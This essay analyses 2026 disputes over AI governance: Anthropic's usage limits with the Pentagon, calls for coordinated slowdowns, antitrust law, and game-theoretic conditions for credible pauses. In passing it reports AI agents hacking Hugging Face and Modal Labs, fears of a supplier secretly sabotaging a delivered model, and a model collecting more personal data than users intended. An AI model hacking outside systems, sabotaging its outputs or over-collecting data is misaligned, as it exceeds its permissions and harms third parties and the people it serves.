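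A limit written in advance gives a supplier much less power than a veto over each operation. Lin found that Anthropic's military usage policy was purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Even so, the charge had some basis. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering to relax a limit, but an officer who had to call the company during an attack could fairly describe that as a veto. If Michael described the proposal correctly, it is hard to reconcile with *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which Amodei denied ever believing that a private company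 should be involved in operational decisions.

Vague wording can have the same effect as giving the supplier a right of approval. Someone has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance and when a weapon is "fully" autonomous. If the supplier decides this during an operation, it has power over that operation.

### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Both sides accepted that a seller may decline terms and a buyer may go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose one. Cancelling the contract would have been an ordinary response to the refusal, but forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic went much further. Just Security similarly argued that courts should defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but not when officials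 use that authority to punish a company for its public advocacy.

The September ruling makes refusing riskier, because a supplier that rejects an essential term may now lose its subcontracts as well as its contract. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA called the precedent troubling. Contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That would make refusals harder to judge, since the public would hear less about the disputed terms and the suppliers' reasons for refusing them.

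Anthropic's strongest point was that it had stated its limits before the 2025 talks. The Pentagon had worked under them for years, so Anthropic did not invent them to gain leverage. But the Pentagon had not promised to accept them forever, and either side could propose new terms for GenAI.mil because it was a new deployment.

The argument from reliability was weaker than it could have been. Amodei told the Pentagon in a January email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer knows a great deal about how its models fail, but the military tests each Claude model before using it and knows far more about weapons. In its public statements during the dispute, Anthropic did not name a test that would settle the matter. It could have offered to lift the limit once military trials showed that Claude attacked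 the wrong target no more often than trained soldiers did under the same conditions.

The argument about reliability also supports only one of the two limits. Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was to the surveillance itself, and a more reliable Claude would be better at surveillance. Anthropic also warned in the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

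### What rivals and their employees did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, but it also allowed all lawful uses. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone.

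If OpenAI had obtained the same limits, the Pentagon could hardly object in principle to suppliers setting them. If its agreement merely restated existing law, OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's position, and Amodei's complaint about the substance was fair. OpenAI revised the wording on surveillance a few days later, which suggests that the first version was ambiguous. The speed of the deal also weakens both the claim that Anthropic held a veto and the claim that refusing protects the public, because a customer can take the same request to a less demanding supplier.

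Some of the rivals' employees supported Anthropic. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, in their personal capacities. They were arguing against their employers' commercial interest, because those companies stood to win Anthropic's military business. But they were defending Anthropic's right to speak and refuse, and had no special knowledge of its motives.

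### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had forced a similar decision eight years earlier. Google was supplying software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After the work became widely known in early 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave the project, and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

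The protest gave Google's managers a business reason to leave Project Maven, whether or not they shared their employees' concern. Google wrote its principles after the Pentagon hired it, so the Pentagon could not have known about them at the time. General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior military officer, later criticised the company for working in China while it was unwilling to work on some Pentagon projects. Other contractors continued the project, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

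### What makes a refusal legible

A sincere supplier can distinguish itself from one that wants power over the military by setting clear limits, not insisting on approving exceptions one by one, treating all customers alike, and making itself easy to replace.

| Feature | What it helps to rule out | Anthropic in 2026 | Google in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow written limits, known before the contract | Inventing limits to gain leverage | Both limits were in the policy throughout, but some words were vague | Published its limits after deciding to leave |
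| The same limits for every customer | Favouring or punishing particular customers | Gave the military looser terms than the public, but kept both limits | Faced criticism over its work in China |
| Technical reasons kept apart from moral ones | Presenting a value judgment as engineering | Mostly did so in public | Employees' objections were openly moral |
| An orderly handover | Exploiting the customer's dependence | Offered its models at nominal cost during the transition | Let the contract run to its end |
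| Acceptance of a court's or legislature's decision | Claiming to stand above the law | Challenged the designation in court | Did not arise |

A company can accept a legislature's decision and still refuse to sell its product for some of the uses the law permits. If Congress expressly allowed mass surveillance with AI, Anthropic could still decline to supply its models for that purpose, just as a printer can decline to print a legal pamphlet. If Congress required the sale and the courts upheld the law, Anthropic would have to comply or stop offering the product. It could not pretend to comply while secretly weakening the model, the kind of sabotage the Pentagon said it feared.

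Anthropic could have answered much of the complaint about a veto with a clause like this:

> Claude may not select and attack targets without a human decision. During an operation, the department alone decides whether a use complies. A former judge chosen by both sides reviews disputed uses afterwards. If the judge finds a breach, Anthropic's only remedy is to end the contract with six months' notice.

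Under this clause the Pentagon could break the limit and face no consequence for months, which is a drawback for a company that fears the restricted use. But nobody would have to call Anthropic during a battle. The clause would be useless to a supplier seeking control over operations, but it would still let a supplier leave if it only wanted to avoid contributing to a particular use. The Pentagon might have rejected it anyway, since Hegseth wanted no limits beyond the law.

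## Asking rivals to slow down too

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it lost a customer and left its competitors free to take the business. A company that asks its whole industry to slow down would restrain its competitors as well as itself, and people trust that request less than they would trust a decision to halt alone.

A developer indifferent to the danger could still profit from a halt if its rivals had to halt too. Suppose halting alone for six months would cost it $300 million, including $250 million in ground lost to rivals, and bring in goodwill worth $100 million. It would lose $200 million overall, so it would carry on. If its rivals had to halt too, it would keep its position and the halt would cost only $50 million, so the goodwill would leave it $50 million ahead. A developer in the lead might gain much more, because nobody could catch up with it.

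But a sincere developer also has good reason to ask rivals to slow down, since halting alone leaves the public exposed to everyone else's models. According to a summary by Fudan University, an earlier Anthropic report urged the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown and warned that a pause by only one would accomplish much less. If sincere and power-seeking developers would both make this request, it is almost no evidence of motive, and outsiders have to judge the terms of the proposed slowdown.

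### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused.

Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada 13 days before the date on the letter. He announced it in July, and it released its first model in November. At the time of the letter, GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market, so the pause would mainly have held back OpenAI while a new competitor hired staff and bought chips. Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would build it himself. He could have said this out of sincere concern or for strategic reasons.

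Most of the other signers had no AI company, so Musk's conduct is little evidence of their motives. But it gave sceptics a lasting example. After the Fable 5 release in June 2026, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* repeated a joke about the AI companies: "They didn't mean pause AI research, they meant pause your AI research".

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

The 2026 calls for a slowdown began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

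On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among them. The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a competitor.

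The signers wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company on similar terms, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A company gives up very little by supporting research into tools for pacing AI, so this endorsement is weak evidence. The employees' signatures are slightly better evidence, because people at rival companies would struggle to agree on a text that favoured one of them. But they could all still benefit from a rule that favoured large companies in general.

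Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September that proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first, accepting embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that companies had done so, and that it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

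Altman backed the idea of a slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, though other forces were still pushing to accelerate. One was President Trump, who dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). David Sacks and Bill Gurley had long argued that leading companies could use a slowdown to lock in their advantage.

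Gavin Baker's reaction was the most awkward for Amodei. Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected because he thought a slowdown would leave a few people in control of the technology. Anthropic could not answer that objection by making sacrifices, since Baker was not asking for proof of good intentions. He would need to see terms that kept the leading companies from ending up in control.

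### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump met the industry's leaders and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described internal controls and risk reviews, then outside auditors and evaluators, and finally boards that would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

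The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signers agreed to check their work rather than slow it down. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the federal communications regulator, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

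An indifferent company would have signed too, because refusing would have annoyed the president and signing committed it to little. The signatures therefore do not show which companies are sincere. The signers' later statements are a little more useful. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The proposals of 30 November

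Two months later Amodei outlined a five-part law. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would limit how fast AI can improve itself, through his 60- to 90-day wait, and pace frontier development more broadly. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

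Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted companies to prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems. Democrats, whose leaders had called for AI legislation, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Even so, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

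A uniform speed limit and a capability ceiling could affect a leader's position quite differently. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If every company must wait 60 days after each new model, both are delayed about equally and the gap stays at three months. If instead no company may go beyond a certain capability until it proves that its safeguards work, and the leader needs six months to do that, the follower reaches the same limit after three months and the lead is gone. Critics can therefore accuse a company of freezing its lead much more plausibly when it proposes a speed limit than when it proposes a ceiling, which is more likely to raise the suspicion that the company is behind.

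### The critics' case

The critics' complaints make a stronger case together, and the first is about cost. Suppose compulsory audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $20 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one. On these numbers, the fixed costs that Sacks objected to could close the smaller company.

The second complaint is about chips. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips. In July he also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers would then have fewer chips and less chance to learn from American models, while American leaders slowed down at a pace they could accept. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight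 models, which anyone can download, but many of the models a crackdown would weaken are open-weight.

If progress were about to stall, a company that had promised investors rapid improvement could also blame a common slowdown instead of its own research. And a voluntary pact can reduce the pressure for a stricter law, because legislators who see companies behaving responsibly may turn to other issues. The Accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

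In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the original policy had been framed "in terms of unilateral commitments". Seven months later Amodei was asking for limits on everyone. A critic can say that Anthropic gave up a rule that restrained only itself and then campaigned for rules that would restrain its competitors.

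### The replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers that these warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert an arms race. Alexander also points to experts with less to gain. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

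This is good evidence that Amodei believes in the danger and wanted rivals to cooperate before he had a company to protect. It doesn't show that he chose the terms of his 2026 proposals for safety alone. His view of the 2023 pause letter is also a problem for his defenders. He now writes that a pause "made little sense back then", when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, so a critic could conclude that he began to favor slowdowns once his company was ahead.

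Amodei's explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous models would behave. Anthropic's position at the time gives this some support. A six-month pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given Anthropic time to catch up, so a company interested only in its ranking might well have supported the letter. But the pause would also have stopped Anthropic from training the stronger models it needed to attract investors.

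The charge that a slowdown would hide a plateau fits the evidence poorly. Amodei argued for pacing because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and later progress supported his view. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Capture would also need a government willing to do Anthropic favours. When Amodei made his September call, the Pentagon was in court defending its blacklisting of his company, and the president opposed regulation. The new Congress may be friendlier, so this reply is weaker for the November proposals.

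It is hard to accuse companies both of wanting to avoid strict laws and of wanting to capture them. A company hoping to avoid legislation would have praised the Accord and stopped there, but Amodei also asked for a law that would let officials block his own products. That counts against avoidance as his motive but doesn't rule out capture. Anthropic's decision to delay its own pretraining helps somewhat more against the charge of capture, because it had no guarantee that competitors would follow.

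### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Even sincere companies might break the law by slowing down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could easily be one.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that a defence cannot rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who say racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. The Justice Department has also treated slow innovation as the harm. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and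 they settled.

A company may still slow down by itself. Rivals may also lobby together for a law, even if they hope it will hurt other competitors, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. The public calls of September and November therefore carry fairly little legal risk. A private understanding about when to resume training would be legally risky. The subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google allege that the companies coordinated.

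Publicly offering to slow down if a rival does too carries more legal risk than it may appear to. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors on a call how it would price if its only competitor did the same. The competitor never agreed, but the commission treated the remarks as an invitation to collude. "We will stay paused if Google pauses too" has a similar structure, though regulators might see a safety pause differently from a price rise.

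*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a joint pause and names antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, which exposes them most to a charge of collusion. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. An independent auditor would reduce the need for competitors to talk to each other, but they would still have agreed to stop together. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, so the companies don't need an agreement with each other.

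So government involvement helps only if it takes the right form. Oil companies once defended a scheme to support petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about it and encouraged it. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940 because Congress had not authorised the scheme. A "morally binding" Accord would probably protect a joint slowdown no better. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is more promising because it allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

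Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A critic may see this as a request for permission to form a cartel, though a sincere company would need the same permission. If officials supervised and published any agreement, outsiders could at least see what the companies had promised each other.

### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

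If a common slowdown is legally difficult and politically unlikely, a company that fears its own technology might have to stop alone. In November 2026, Alexander's *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") argued against people who say that companies worried about AI safety must stop regardless of what rivals do, and that their employees should resign.

Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks this probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe at the end. If they stop now, he argues, they lose that lead and careless companies build the most dangerous systems. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the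 AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his second choice was for the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving describes a company that stops training its most capable models and moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause.

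Alexander could answer that companies should promise to pause once their rivals do, giving up nothing in the meantime. Irving denies that such a promise is always easier to obtain. To keep it, a company must decide from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

Others doubt Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares it with the openly aggressive view that America should race to dominate. He grants that Alexander's version is more thoughtful, but says both amount to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Any company could say this about itself, so it doesn't help outsiders identify a sincere one. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use when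 it matters.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander and argues that developers can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. An AI company sponsored the blog post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. If his argument is right, the market power that critics see as the hidden purpose of a slowdown also pays for safety, and observers will find it very hard to tell which of the two a developer wants.

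### When a conditional pause is believable

A simple game shows when Irving's kind of pause could work. Every month, companies A and B each choose whether to pause or train. The numbers are what each company gains that month, including the value it puts on safety.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A trains | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

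In any single month, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose A pauses first, and we compare B's payoffs over a year. If A's pause is unconditional, B will keep training, because training alone for 12 months yields 60 and joining the pause yields 36. If A will resume after two months unless B has joined, holding out yields B only 20 (5 a month for two months, then 1 a month for ten), so B does better by joining. The same is true whenever A would wait less than six months before resuming. A conditional pause can therefore be more persuasive to a competitor than an unconditional one.

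A risks little by trying. If B refuses, A finishes the year with 10 instead of the 12 it would have had by training throughout. If B joins, A gets 36. Trying is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least an 8% chance that B will join. The example leaves out any lasting damage from the two lost months, which would matter a lot to a company whose lead was less than one month.

The threat to resume is believable only if A would want to carry it out. In the table it would, because training alongside B gives A 1 a month and staying paused gives it 0. But a company might believe that two companies racing is more dangerous than one. If it valued that outcome at −2, it would stay paused, and B could ignore the deadline. So a conditional pause works only if the company fears the race but would still rather rejoin it than leave it to others. Alexander's main premise, that careful companies do more good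 in the race than out of it, would make Irving's plan credible.

Ambiguous evidence weakens the threat. Suppose that after two months A has to guess whether B has really paused, and is equally likely to be wrong whether B has paused or not. If A wrongly concludes that B is training, it resumes and so does B. If A wrongly concludes that B has paused, it stays paused while B trains. With perfect evidence, B expects 36 from joining the pause and 20 from continuing to train. When A guesses wrong 30% of the time, B expects 30 from joining and 32 from continuing. Above an error rate of about 27%, B does better to keep training.

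A company planning such a pause should therefore say beforehand what evidence would show that training had stopped. Evaluators embedded at both companies could confirm this. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a more ambitious solution for governments. A group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday proposes to stop making chips that can train new frontier models, gradually retire the existing chips, and replace them with ones that are useful only for running approved models. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then need chips that are hard to buy. The group thinks a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders want one.

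Two companies that cared nothing for safety and wanted to save money on research could face the same payoffs as the companies in the table. A cartel and a sincere safety agreement both depend on detecting and punishing any member that violates it, so an outsider cannot tell which is which from good enforcement.

### Five tests for a common restraint

The terms a leader offers its rivals can give further evidence of its sincerity. A strategic leader wants to keep its lead and burden its competitors, so a sincere leader should offer clauses that make both difficult.

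| Test | A clause that would pass | What a strategic leader would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the leader bear the largest burden? | Only a model stronger than any on the market triggers the wait | Followers could catch up in the meantime |
| Are small firms exempt? | The rules cover only companies that spend over $1 billion a year on computing | Small competitors would avoid the fixed costs |
| Do outsiders write the rule? | A public agency sets the thresholds and publishes what companies asked for | It could not fit the thresholds to its own models |
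| Does it expire? | The rule lapses after two years unless Congress renews it | It could not count on a permanent barrier |
| Would the proposer accept it while behind? | The company promises not to seek looser terms if it loses its lead | It could not abandon the rule when the rule stopped suiting it |

The result of the first test depends on which models the wait covers. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the proposed law did the same, a follower could train a model equal to the leader's and use it immediately, which would gradually shrink the lead. The leader would keep its lead if every new model from a large developer triggered the wait. The 2023 letter did well on this test because it would have restrained the leader most, but some signatories stood to gain from that.

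Exempting small firms addresses Sacks's complaint but makes the rules somewhat less safe, since a small company can also produce a dangerous model. A sincere leader might therefore reject the exemption, and could instead offer to pay for small firms' audits through a levy on the largest developers. That would remove the competitive advantage without leaving a gap in the rules.

The Accord fails the third test if Wheeler is right that companies define their own oversight. Amodei's plan does better because Congress would write the law. However, he supplied the outline, and Anthropic will have more experts to send to the drafting sessions than most of its critics do.

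The government's power to order halts could have an expiry date even if each halt ended only once the model was found to be no longer dangerous. When the power expired, legislators would have to look again at whether the rule had reduced danger or only the number of competitors.

The last test is the hardest to fake, but it is also the hardest to apply because a company is seldom ahead and behind at the same time. Musk supported a pause before his company had a product, and nobody knows whether he would have accepted one a year later. Amodei could make the test easier to apply by publishing the promise in the table now, while Anthropic is near the front, and asking the company's evaluators to report any attempt to weaken the rule after a competitor overtakes Anthropic.
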